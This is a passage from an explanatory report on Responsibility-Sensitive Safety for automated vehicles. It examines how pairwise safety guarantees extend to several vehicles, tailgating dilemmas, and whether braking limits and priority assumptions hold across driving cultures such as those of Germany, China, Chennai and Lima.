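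The test also counts a crash as preventable only if a reference driver could avoid it by braking, so some crashes it counts as unpreventable may be avoidable by swerving. This matters most where cars meet at an angle, as on roundabouts, where the UN model could prevent only 57.5% of CARS's collisions. The method includes only one offender at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists.

All three reference drivers could prevent 73.8% of the city collisions that CARS found, and none of them could prevent 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the ego vehicle should have avoided the crash depends on which reference driver the tester chooses.

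## Do guarantees about two vehicles hold when several interact?

Guarantees about two vehicles extend to several if every driver follows the rules, since the utopia theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers any number of cars on a multi-lane road. If one driver breaks the rules, the ego vehicle can meet all its obligations to the car ahead and still be hit by the car behind.

### One constraint for each vehicle

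RSS handles several road users by treating the ego vehicle and each of them as a separate pair. Each dangerous situation sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation. For example, if the ego vehicle must brake at 6 m/s² or more because of the car ahead, and must not speed up because of a second car, braking at 6 m/s² satisfies both limits.

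With ten cars nearby, the ego vehicle makes ten short calculations, one for each car. If it considered the cars jointly and each could do one of five things, it would have to check almost ten million combinations.

The shortcut only works if the constraints never contradict one another. On a road where all lanes share the same geometry, they don't:

- Lengthwise, a car that is too close ahead requires the ego vehicle to brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or more. A car behind requires it to brake at no more than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The first value is smaller than the second, so there is always a permitted range, such as 6 to 8 m/s².
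- Sideways, a car on the left and a car on the right each require the ego vehicle to stop moving toward them. Driving straight ahead satisfies both.

Every car can therefore carry out all its duties at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then apply the inductive argument from the single-lane case to any two cars on the road. Since it holds for every pair, no two cars collide.

The duties in RSS were deliberately chosen to avoid such conflicts. The researchers consider adding a duty to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead was braking at the same time, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate and brake at once. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. RSS therefore leaves this duty out, and a driver's only duty to the car behind in the same lane is not to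 brake harder than the assumed limit.

Avoidance rules less restrained than those of RSS can fail when several agents interact. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) describes three moving agents in positions from which any two could avoid each other if the third were absent. All three try to avoid a collision, but their constraints conflict and they come closer than the safety distance. The paper calls such positions "leaky corners". Finding them exactly requires a model of all three agents' relative motion, which is hard to compute. RSS avoids the problem among compliant drivers because it responds to every threat by having the car slow down or stop drifting, and a car can do both at the same time.

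### Where routes cross

When lanes merge or cross, "forward" and "sideways" no longer mean the same thing for every car, and the constraints can conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a blue car near a yellow car and a red car, each on its own route. The blue car must continue straight along the yellow route to stay clear of the yellow car, but it must also keep to the center of the red route, which goes in a different direction, to stay clear of the red car.

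The remedy is to measure each car's duties along its own route. The blue car's duty toward the yellow car is then to stop moving sideways, and its duty toward the red car is to brake, so it can do both. Of two cars approaching a crossing, the one nearer to the shared area counts as being in front. They are at a safe distance lengthwise in any of these cases:

- Any car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route.
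- If the car in front brakes as hard as the limit allows, the other can brake and stay behind it.
- The two cars cannot reach any shared point at the same time.

The new definitions also prevent needless braking on priority roads. A car approaching on a side street has a high sideways speed relative to the main road, so the old definitions would have required main-road traffic to slow down for every such car.

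When the ego vehicle cannot tell which route another car will take, it must work out its duty for each possible route and fulfil all of those duties. Parking lots have no routes, so RSS predicts arcs of motion instead, and the proper response is usually for a car to brake along its own arc. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not define this response as moving away from the other car, because a vehicle threatened from two sides could then receive contradictory instructions.

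They say the inductive proof's extension to crossing routes is easy to verify, but do not write it out. Hasuo notes that RSS rules need a separate proof for each driving scenario, that even a simple scenario takes real work, and that the number of scenarios is huge. But a proven rule remains valid, so the collection of proven rules can grow over time.

### A driver too close behind

Suppose the ego vehicle and a human driver 15 meters behind it are both traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate $b$. The human reacts after $\rho_h = 1.5$ seconds and then brakes at $B = 8$ m/s².

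During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by $b\rho_h^2/2$, and at the end of it the human is faster by $b\rho_h$. The gap goes on shrinking until the two speeds match. In total it shrinks by

$$\frac{b\rho_h^2}{2} + \frac{(b\rho_h)^2}{2(B-b)} = \frac{\rho_h^2}{2}\cdot\frac{bB}{B-b}$$

which is $9b/(8-b)$ meters with these numbers. This equals 15 meters when $b$ is 5 m/s². At that rate, the speeds match after four seconds, when both cars are doing 5 m/s and the bumpers are just touching. If the ego vehicle brakes any harder, the human hits it. As in the mid-braking correction to the RSS formula, the smallest gap occurs while both cars are still moving.

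Braking more gently to spare the human driver behind lengthens the ego vehicle's stopping distance from 39.1 meters at 8 m/s² to 62.5 meters at 5 m/s². A rule based only on the car ahead does not account for this trade-off. If that car is too close and RSS requires braking at 6 m/s², the human runs into the ego vehicle with a speed difference of about 7 m/s. At 8 m/s², the difference is 12 m/s. Under RSS, the human would be responsible in both cases.

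A rule that covers both the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the ego vehicle is also following a car at 25 m/s, at the minimum RSS distance, which is 30 meters with the values from the earlier braking example. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second before it starts to brake. The ego vehicle then has 56.6 meters in which to stop. But the human driver behind needs 76.6 meters to stop and starts 15 meters back, so the ego vehicle would have to travel at least 61.6 meters to avoid being hit. That is 5 meters more than it has, so it cannot avoid both collisions however it varies its braking.

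The ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at 7.7 m/s. If it brakes just hard enough to avoid that car, at about 5.5 m/s², the human driver hits it with a speed difference of 5 m/s and may still push it into the car ahead.

The table gives the hardest constant braking that avoids a collision with the human at various distances. The last column is the gap the ego vehicle would then need to the car ahead.

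| Gap behind | Hardest braking that spares the human | Ego vehicle's stopping distance | Gap needed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.9 m/s² | 109 m | 83 m |
| 10 m | 4.2 m/s² | 74 m | 48 m |
| 15 m | 5.0 m/s² | 62.5 m | 36 m |
| 25 m | 6.1 m/s² | 52 m | 25 m |
| 37.5 m | 8.0 m/s² | 39 m | 12.5 m |

With six more meters ahead, the ego vehicle in the example could have avoided both collisions.

When a human driver follows the ego vehicle too closely and the road ahead is clear, the fifth RSS rule, on avoiding accidents that others would cause, may require the ego vehicle to brake more gently. But if the proper response to a car ahead requires braking at 6 m/s², RSS does not allow the ego vehicle to brake at only 5 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind.

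Designers can give the driver behind some protection by assuming that the ego vehicle will brake gently. De Iaco and colleagues give this as one reason, besides passenger comfort, for using a moderate value of $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. If the ego vehicle never needs to brake harder than 4 m/s², the human in the example can stop from as little as 9 meters behind, but the minimum RSS distance to the car ahead grows from 30 to 58 meters.

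### Leaving room for human error

*Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) analyzes this problem for traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles share a lane. Human drivers who disregard the safety rules can force an automated vehicle to collide with either the car ahead or the car behind. Qi extends this dilemma to lines of any number of vehicles and calls the result a "polylemma". In a polylemma, one vehicle's violation makes at least one crash between neighbors inevitable, and the other vehicles can only affect where in the line it happens.

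Qi proposes a strategy that tolerates human error. Automated vehicles keep an additional gap and prepare to brake moderately, so that they have room to slow down without surprising the driver behind. The additional gap is the same remedy as the six extra meters in the example.

Using recorded trajectories of real traffic, Qi estimated how the strategy would change risk and road capacity. If half of all vehicles were automated and used it, the risk from human error would fall by 80%. The reduction may exceed half because each automated vehicle protects more than one neighbor. If automated and human-driven vehicles are mixed at random in equal numbers, a human driver has a 75% chance of having an automated vehicle directly ahead or behind.

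The strategy reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry, by an amount that depends on traffic speed. In the example, if every car left 36 meters instead of 30, a lane of five-meter cars at 25 m/s would carry about 2,200 vehicles an hour instead of 2,570, a loss of 15%. The 80% reduction is in calculated risk, not in observed crashes, and it assumes people drive around automated vehicles as they did in the recordings.

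### Braking along a line of cars

A driver who cannot see past the car ahead starts braking only after that car does, so delays add up along a line of cars. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues simulated this in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2025). The vehicles averaged 130 km/h on a 5 km stretch of highway with two lanes in each direction, and one suddenly braked at 9 m/s².

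Human drivers controlled all the simulated vehicles, and the equipment only warned them sooner. Unassisted drivers took 2.5 seconds to react, and warned drivers took 0.75 seconds. On-board sensors took up to 0.1 seconds to detect braking and could not see through the vehicle in front. Radio messages between vehicles took about as long but could come directly from a vehicle several places ahead.

| Position behind the braking vehicle | No equipment | Sensors | Radio messages |
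|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 s | 0.85 s | about 0.8 s |
| Second | 5.0 s | 1.7 s | about 0.8 s |
| Third | 7.5 s | 2.55 s | about 0.8 s |

At 130 km/h, the second unassisted driver covers 181 meters before touching the brakes, while a driver warned by radio covers about 29.

Collisions fell by half when 45% of vehicles had both radio and sensors. The same reduction required about 55% of vehicles with radio alone, or about 66% with sensors alone. Radio helps little when few vehicles have it, because both the braking vehicle and the one receiving the warning need it. If 20% of vehicles have radio, only 4% of pairs can communicate.

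The delays for unassisted drivers are probably too long for much real traffic, because drivers often see brake lights through or around the car ahead. The simulated vehicles were also too close together from the start. When two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed times its response time, which is 90 meters for an unassisted driver at 130 km/h. The simulated road held 60 vehicles per kilometer. Even if this figure covers all four lanes, each vehicle had only 67 meters of lane, including its own length.

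The car-following theorem fails when the car ahead runs into something, because a collision can stop it faster than any brakes could. If one driver follows too closely and crashes, the braking assumption can fail for the next driver, even if the next driver has kept a proper distance. Accumulated delay would not break the theorem, because the ego vehicle responds to the car directly ahead, and if that car starts braking late, it also stops later.

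### How a swerve endangers someone else

Swerving into the next lane can shift the danger to a driver there. Suppose the ego vehicle, at 25 m/s, swerves around an obstacle and lands 20 meters in front of a car doing 30 m/s. For a human with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the RSS distance at these speeds is about 99 meters, so this driver is now far too close without having done anything wrong. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the human can slow to the same speed with about 11 meters to spare. If the ego vehicle has to brake at 6 m/s² as soon as it arrives, the human hits it with a speed difference of about 13 m/s.

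The RSS conditions for a legal evasive maneuver are meant to prevent this, but the test of whether the maneuver respects other road users applies only at its start, while the ordinary duties continue throughout. A swerve can therefore begin legally and become improper halfway, when the ego vehicle gets too close laterally to a car in the next lane. The ego vehicle must then stop moving sideways, possibly while still partly in the obstacle's path.

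The driver behind is also at risk, because the swerve may reveal a stopped or braking car that the ego vehicle was hiding. De Iaco and colleagues allow for this by making each car's following distance depend on the two cars ahead of it. If the second car in a line swerves around the first, the third must be able to stop for the first with twice the usual response time, which covers the second driver's reaction and then the third's. With the values from the tailgating example, the third car must stay 48 meters behind the first instead of 30, counting the gap between the first two cars.

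The proof sketch covers lines of cars of any length on a straight road, working from the front backward. The first car is far enough from anything ahead to brake or swerve safely. Each later car is safe if those ahead of it are safe and it keeps the new distance. If one car follows too closely, the argument no longer holds for any car behind it.

### What joint proofs have to assume

Many computer-checked proofs about driving still involve only two cars, including those by Strauss and Mitsch. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves safety on a single lane both for an ego vehicle behind another car and for one ahead of it. The two cases can be proved separately because each involves only two cars. A car with one vehicle ahead and another behind needs a single action that is safe for both, and no such action exists in the tailgating example.

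Researchers have proved safety for longer lines of vehicles by assuming more about the drivers. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) covers a lane with any mixture of human and automated vehicles. The proof starts with the first vehicle and shows that, if it is automated, it can stop in time even if the vehicle it follows never moves. This first vehicle never reverses and its deceleration is finite, so the same argument works for the next automated vehicle, and so on down the line. The human drivers are assumed to follow a fixed mathematical model of car-following, so the proof does not cover a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds.

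Other proofs assume that every vehicle has a specified controller or follows a contract. *C2TE* (2025) proves that no two vehicles collide while merging into a platoon, a closely spaced group that travels together, but its method controls all of them. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) proves, without central coordination, that the whole system is safe if every vehicle drives safely in each type of situation, such as approaching a junction. The RSS utopia theorem has the same form, and neither guarantee holds if one driver does not comply.

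*Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* (2018) requires less of human drivers. It aims for safety with any mix of human-driven and automated vehicles, and the automated ones must respect the margins that human drivers need, including allowance for slow reactions when the vehicle ahead brakes. This protects a driver who reacts slowly, but it does not make a driver who follows at 15 meters drop back.

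Much recent work on groups of robots uses control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of a safe region. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that researchers often break a group into pairs and consider only the least safe pair. It proposes handling all the constraints at once, with weights for how far each agent should depart from its intended path. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) states that pairwise constraints only approximate the full problem, but describes it as reasonable to assume that they can be combined in most cases. According to *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), pairwise constraints may leave an agent in a crowd with no permitted action. It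 proposes making at least one agent responsible for each constraint, which requires all the agents to agree on the assignments. A human driver cannot take part in such an agreement.

*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary traffic, in which two automated cars meet at an intersection without signals. If each has its own safety system, both may stop and wait indefinitely for the other. They don't collide, so a proof of collision avoidance would still hold, but neither car crosses the intersection.

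In this system, a roadside computer combines its own sensor data with data from the automated vehicles and predicts everyone's movements for the next three seconds. It looks for collisions, ignored stop signals, deadlocks and stalled vehicles. If a vehicle's plan is unsafe, the computer sends a replacement path, choosing the paths jointly so that, for example, one car goes while the other yields. If no good combination exists, the system falls back on cautious braking.

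Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with seven driving systems. Safety violations fell by 87.8% on average, and driving scores rose by 70%. The system cannot override human drivers or pedestrians. It is meant to keep traffic safe from moment to moment only if its perception and predictions are accurate and the vehicles follow their assigned paths closely. An unexpected move by a person makes the predictions wrong, much as a violation breaks a behavioral assumption in RSS but, unlike in RSS, the computer can make a new prediction a moment later and redirect several vehicles at once.

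### Drivers who react to the ego vehicle

All these methods need some description of how other people drive, but people may drive differently around an automated vehicle. *A Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Lane Change* (2020) warns that human drivers may exploit the tolerance of automated cars once they notice it, for example by texting or following more closely than they would follow a person. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

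Qi's additional gap could provoke such a reaction. If the ego vehicle leaves 36 meters ahead of it, a five-meter car can move into the middle, with about 15 meters in front and behind. Rebuilding the gap by driving 1 m/s slower than the new car takes about 20 seconds, so if somebody cuts in every 20 seconds, the ego vehicle never gets its gap back. If it slows down more abruptly, it endangers the driver behind, whom the extra gap was meant to protect.

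The ego vehicle's braking also affects the driver behind. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) considers a human following a driverless car that brakes automatically in an emergency. The automated vehicle may respond to danger sooner and brake harder than the human expects. Shortening the ego vehicle's response time does not shorten the reaction time of the driver behind, although real crash data do not show that abrupt stops explain why people so often run into driverless cars.

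Limits taken from recordings of human traffic may therefore not fit the traffic around an automated fleet. The SHRP 2 recordings, for example, date from a time when hardly anyone encountered a driverless car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about simulators. They imagine new driving software that very rarely does something strange, confusing human drivers and causing a crash. A simulator that accurately predicted the old software's accident rate could miss this because it doesn't model how people react to the strange action. The same reasoning applies to a braking limit or response time measured before the software changed.

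## Do the same assumptions hold in different driving cultures?

A braking limit measured on a German highway may not fit traffic in Chennai or Lima. Supporters of RSS answer that its parameters can be changed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, separates explicit road rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance. It calls the implicit rules "culturally relative", since the meaning of a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy, and proposes tuning the RSS parameters to what each society expects. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) compares this to how authorities set speed limits. One country could require automated vehicles to keep longer distances, while another could prefer them to blend into traffic.

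Adjusting RSS's parameters for each country works if countries differ only in numerical bounds. Hasuo lists as future work a version of RSS that would also adapt its principles of responsibility to different countries and driving cultures. In Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, one of the model's creators acknowledges a related criticism, that human judgment involves culture as well as law, while RSS seems to cover only the law, and replies that RSS formalizes the common sense of human judgment. This reply leaves open whether common sense on the road is the same everywhere.

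### A custom is not a braking limit

Suppose drivers in some country usually leave 31 meters at 30 m/s, where RSS requires 39 with the values from the earlier braking example. Engineers could make the ego vehicle fit in by lowering the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead from 8 to 7 m/s², which would reduce the required distance to 31 meters. But this wouldn't change how hard local cars can brake. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle can hit it at 9.8 m/s in the worst case.

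The parameter describes how hard the driver ahead might brake, and a local custom of following closely is no reason to expect gentler braking. More cautious values don't invalidate the proof, so a regulator can require longer gaps. Some other parameters do vary from place to place, such as how far drivers exceed the speed limit, how much grip the roads have and how many trucks use them.

### Highway recordings from several countries

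*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared highway recordings covering 44,475 km of driving in Germany, 6,541 km in China and 5,068 km in the United States. Speeds in Germany were mostly between 15 and 45 m/s, while speeds in China and the United States were between 0 and 25 m/s.

Much of this difference probably comes from traffic jams, which would slow German drivers too. The researchers sorted drivers into three equal groups by speed and acceleration, and the middle group averaged 24 km/h in China and 28 km/h in the United States. Hardly anyone drives that slowly on an open highway, and the paper that introduced the Chinese recordings is about congestion.

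The other differences are just as hard to interpret:

- *Acceleration.* The middle group averaged 1.2 m/s² in the United States and 0.32 m/s² in China. Noise in video tracking inflates acceleration, so some of the gap may come from how each team processed its video.
- *Lane changes.* About 32% of the Chinese trajectories and 29% of the American ones included a lane change. The share depends on how much road the camera covered, because a longer stretch gives each driver more chances to change lanes.
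- *Safety margins.* Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The most common values were around 12 and 30 seconds in China, and 17 and 35 seconds in the United States. But Lu and colleagues averaged over neighbors on all sides, so these figures do not show how much room drivers left to the car ahead.

Lu and colleagues include compliance with traffic rules in driving culture, but their results cover only speed, acceleration, lane changes, driving style and safety margins. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about structural assumptions.

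The researchers mainly wanted to adapt a driving program from one country to another. A program trained on German data reproduced Chinese times to collision with a typical error of 5.5 seconds. After they adjusted it with 1.33% of the Chinese data, or about 87 km of driving, the error fell to 1.8 seconds. A developer can therefore adapt a program to imitate ordinary local driving with little local data, but checking a limit on extreme behavior takes far more. By the rule of three, 87 km without a violation would rule out only rates above one violation per 29 km.

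*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) examined car-following and slowing down in ten open datasets from several countries, on highways and in cities. The distributions overlapped substantially, which supports using one model with adjustable numbers. The clear differences were in two safety measures, time to collision and time headway (how many seconds one car travels behind another). When the researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead, to American data, it performed much worse on data from elsewhere.

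The Chinese datasets had the shortest distances between cars in every scenario, yet their times to collision were high, at around 16 seconds. This can happen when drivers closely match the speed of the car ahead. For example, with 10 meters between two cars, 16 seconds to collision means the gap is closing at only 0.6 m/s. Driving this way is comfortable unless somebody brakes hard. At 20 m/s, RSS requires 22 meters even when the speeds match exactly. Other drivers would constantly cut in front of an automated vehicle that kept this distance where others keep 10 meters.

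### New York, Haifa and Lima

Recordings of highway traffic rarely show people working out who goes first. DiPirro, Sandhaus and colleagues studied this with a driving simulator in New York and Haifa, Israel (*Characterizing Cultural Differences in Naturalistic Driving Interactions*). They recruited 85 pairs of people, but nine pairs stopped early because of motion sickness. The two people in each pair sat side by side in virtual-reality headsets and met at seven kinds of intersection where the right of way was ambiguous. They were not told that they were sharing a virtual world. The researchers analyzed 380 of these encounters.

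The researchers measured how far the cars' movements in each city departed from a computed baseline path. At a merge, drivers in Haifa accelerated more slowly when they arrived first. In one left-turn scenario, they also turned more sharply. The researchers suspect the law explains the sharper turns, since drivers in Israel turn left only when oncoming traffic has stopped, while New Yorkers often turn across moving traffic. If so, a developer could find this difference in the traffic code.

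DiPirro and colleagues conclude that culture mattered more than individual differences where drivers had to turn, but their statistical test only weakly supports this. They randomly swapped encounters between the two cities to see whether chance could produce departures from the baseline as large as those they had observed. Of 20 such tests, one fell below the usual 5% threshold, as expected from chance alone. The researchers point out that the groups were small, with 8 to 25 encounters each, and that the measure gives the size of a group's departure from the baseline but not its direction. A direct comparison of the two cities did show differences. Most participants were under 35, and the researchers describe location as only a partial stand-in for culture.

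A smaller study, *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026), found even less difference. It showed 20 five-second dashcam clips, half from Lima and half from New York, to ten student drivers from each city. They were asked how hazardous each scene was, what could have caused a crash, who had the right of way and whether pedestrians could safely cross. The drivers' answers were similar regardless of where they or the clips came from. Ten AI models that interpret images and text gave noticeably different answers from the drivers, and on the rating questions the gap was wider for the Lima clips.

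The study counts against strong claims that drivers in different countries perceive traffic differently. But people who agree about who has priority may still behave differently when they are trying to get somewhere, and the study did not observe anyone driving. The researchers also chose the clips on which the AI models' outputs differed most, so the scenes were unusual for both cities.

### Different rules fail in different places

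Countries cannot be ranked simply by how law-abiding their drivers are. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of research, blogs and expert opinion, cites a survey of 32 countries. Over 55% of respondents in North America and Europe reported speeding, a higher share than in Asia, Oceania or Africa. These figures are self-reported, and people may be more willing to admit to speeding where it carries little stigma.

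Chandra, Bera and Manocha (2020), in *StylePredict*, found a similar pattern in recorded traffic from Pittsburgh, New Delhi, Beijing and Singapore. In Pittsburgh, 83% of aggressive maneuvers were speeding and the rest were sudden lane changes. In New Delhi, speeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes made up 27% each, and weaving 18%. The program detects speeding by how quickly a vehicle comes upon slower ones, so it measures speed relative to other traffic, not the legal limit. The percentages would also fit very small counts, such as five speeding maneuvers out of six in Pittsburgh, and in New Delhi three each of speeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes and two of weaving, out of eleven. Chandra and colleagues caution that one city may not represent its country.

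If the pattern is real, an assumption about top speed needs the most care in Pittsburgh, while in New Delhi the assumption that drivers stay in their lanes is at least as doubtful.

### Traffic without lanes

*Beyond Lanes* (Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 36 minutes of drone video from a busy main road in Chennai, India. The road officially has six lanes, but drivers use the whole width. Of the 5,891 vehicles, 71% were two-wheelers, 20% were cars and 7% were auto-rickshaws.

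To measure following distances, the researchers first had to decide who was following whom. They counted a vehicle as a possible leader if it overlapped sideways with the one behind, that is, if

$$|y_k - y_f| \le \frac{W_f + W_k}{2}$$

where $y_k$ and $y_f$ are the sideways positions of the two vehicles' centers and $W_k$ and $W_f$ are their widths. The nearest such vehicle is the leader. When both vehicles had moved steadily for at least three seconds, the median gap was 1.21 seconds for cars and 0.49 seconds for two-wheelers. At 5 m/s, a typical speed in dense traffic, RSS requires 0.84 seconds. About three quarters of the two-wheelers were closer than that, but only about a quarter of the cars.

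Other researchers describe the same difficulty in identifying the vehicle ahead. *Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (2025) points out that, without lanes, several vehicles may be in front at once. *Self-Driven Particle Model for Mixed Traffic and Other Disordered Flows* (2018) includes drivers who follow a vehicle off to one side and drivers who follow between two vehicles, and tests its model on data from an Indian city. RSS can handle several leaders, since the ego vehicle obeys the strictest limit, but problems arise when the leader changes.

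Suppose the ego vehicle is 1.8 meters wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane at 10 m/s. A motorcyclist rides along the lane marking at the same speed, 2 meters ahead. The motorcycle is 0.8 meters wide, so it clears the ego vehicle's path by 45 centimeters and does not count as its leader. Certad and colleagues recorded motorcyclists accelerating sideways at up to 0.84 m/s² on a German campus. At that rate, the motorcycle would enter the ego vehicle's path in about a second. The ego vehicle would then be following at 2 meters, but RSS requires 9.1 meters.

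Changing the braking limit does not solve this problem. Lowering the assumed maximum for the rider from 8 m/s² to 7 m/s² shortens the required gap to 8.2 meters, and raising it to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap to 10.3 meters, but neither change keeps anyone out of the gap. A longer gap makes the problem worse because it gives riders more room to enter. RSS relies on its rule against reckless cutting in to keep them out.

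The model could instead treat the rider as dangerous from the start, because 45 centimeters may be less than the safe sideways distance. The ego vehicle might then have to brake for most of the motorcycles that pass it, on a road where seven in ten vehicles are two-wheelers.

Drivers can only be expected to keep to their lanes where lanes are clearly marked. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) notes that many roads in India have unclear markings or none, and criticizes an earlier traffic model for assuming that all drivers comply equally. The RSS version for parking lots does not depend on markings, but its usual response is to brake, which would make travel slow in dense traffic like Chennai's.

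Traffic without lanes is still orderly in some ways. Agrawal and colleagues found that stop-and-go waves traveled backward along the Chennai road at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, within the range measured in traffic with lanes. *A Hybrid Microscopic Model for Multimodal Traffic* (2022) uses drone data from Athens to show that motorcycles form their own lanes while cars keep to the marked ones. Lane discipline therefore depends on the type of vehicle as well as the country. A formal model could perhaps treat these virtual lanes as routes, though its designers would need a way to detect the lanes and a proof that the rules still work when the lanes shift.

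### Who goes first, and how drivers say so

Priority rules also vary in practice. According to Dong and colleagues, drivers on a main road in China commonly slow down to let vehicles from a side road merge, even when they have the right of way, while drivers in North America seldom do. Suppose the ego vehicle is on the main road at 50 km/h, and a driver who expects this courtesy pulls out 20 meters ahead at 3 m/s. RSS requires a gap of 25.1 meters. Raising the other car's assumed braking limit from 8 to 10 m/s² adds only 11 centimeters, because a car moving at 3 m/s stops almost at once in either case. The important assumption is whether the other driver will wait, and no value of the braking limit can express it.

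The ego vehicle would still brake for this driver under the third RSS rule, which covers right of way. A local driver would have slowed earlier, after seeing the other car approach the junction.

Merging customs differ within Europe too. Dong and colleagues cite a comparison in which drivers in Britain expect a car joining a motorway to accelerate, while drivers in Germany clearly prefer it to slow down. An ego vehicle on the motorway that made room for the merging car in the wrong place could end up beside it.

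Drivers settle many such cases with lights and horns, whose meanings also vary. The table lists some of the differences that Dong and colleagues report.

| Country | Double flash of the lights | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Intention to overtake or merge | Very uncommon, legal only as a warning |
| Italy | Warning | Very common, also used socially |
| China | Warning, for example of an obstacle | Common, also used to express emotion |
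| United States | Mostly an alert, sometimes thanks | Uncommon outside big cities |

In Hungary, two quick headlight flashes can mean that the driver is yielding. An automated vehicle that learned this meaning and then drove in Germany might pull out in front of a driver who was flashing to signal that they would not yield.

The evidence for these meanings is thin. Dong and colleagues found very few scientific studies of light signals and gestures, and several of their entries on horns rely on travel blogs. Some entries on lights, such as the British one about a vehicle with a fault, seem to describe hazard lights instead of headlights.

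The RSS distance formulas use only positions, speeds and limits on motion, so a misread signal cannot affect them. However, the ego vehicle then ignores information that human drivers rely on. Hasuo suggests extending RSS to cover intentions, since the responsibilities of other drivers change when a car has its turn signal on. Such an extension would also need local rules, because in Brazil, for example, drivers do not widely use turn signals for turns or lane changes, according to Dong and colleagues.

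### Fitting in or keeping to the rules

A car that ignores local customs may be unable to move. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to join a main road and assumes that nobody will make room for it. If other cars pass at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and it needs a gap of $t$ seconds, its average wait is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda t} - \lambda t - 1}{\lambda}$$

An automated car that needs a five-second gap waits about 17 seconds on average when one car passes every two seconds on average. When one passes every second, it waits nearly two and a half minutes, and a queue builds up behind it. Where drivers expect to make room, a human would edge forward and get through much sooner.

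In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Amnon Shashua, one of the creators of RSS, describes merging into dense traffic as a negotiation and warns that a car waiting for an opening can block others. GearBrain's *Watch Mobileye's autonomous car push through traffic as assertively as a human* quotes him on testing in Jerusalem, a city "notorious for aggressive driving", where an overcautious car could cause congestion or even an accident. He wants the car to drive "like a local driver". *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that defensive driving may work well among cautious drivers but much worse among aggressive ones, and vice versa. It proposes tuning the driving software for each country, but leaves open what this would cost and who would be responsible for it.

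The argument against having automated vehicles follow local driving customs is that some customs kill people. If most drivers in a city follow half a second behind the car ahead, or roll through stop signs, a program trained to imitate them will do the same. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted automated vehicles to adapt to local customs about yielding. Another argued that they should obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. The two positions are compatible as long as someone can tell a courtesy from a dangerous habit. The paper makes local communities responsible for defining courteous conduct and regulators responsible for keeping it within legal and ethical bounds. But an action can be both courteous and dangerous, as when a car slows to let another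 merge while a third is following too closely behind.

Developers can ease the conflict by separating what the ego vehicle assumes about other drivers from how it drives. At a roundabout where drivers ignore priority, it can be ready for them to pull out and still yield correctly. This separation takes some care in RSS, which uses the same limits for both the assumptions and the ego vehicle's own behavior. The separation also does not get a stuck car moving, because a vehicle that assumes worse behavior from others waits longer.

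*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposes ranking a car's rules, with safety at the top. For lower-ranked rules, the car may learn parameters from local data, such as how much clearance to leave around an obstacle. The paper argues that this lets the car adapt to the driving culture without compromising safety, even if somebody has tampered with the data. That holds only for dangers that the top rules cover. If the top rule only forbids collisions and the car learns its clearance from drivers who pass cyclists at 30 centimeters, it may follow every rule while passing too close to avoid a cyclist who wobbles. The top rule therefore also needs a minimum clearance, and somebody has to decide how far a cyclist in that city might reasonably be expected to swerve.

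## Can a model avoid fixed limits, or notice when they fail?

A model can work without a single fixed limit, and it can often detect when another driver exceeds one. But every method researchers have proposed assumes something about other road users, and the fastest violations leave almost no time to react after a vehicle detects them.

### Assuming whatever is physically possible

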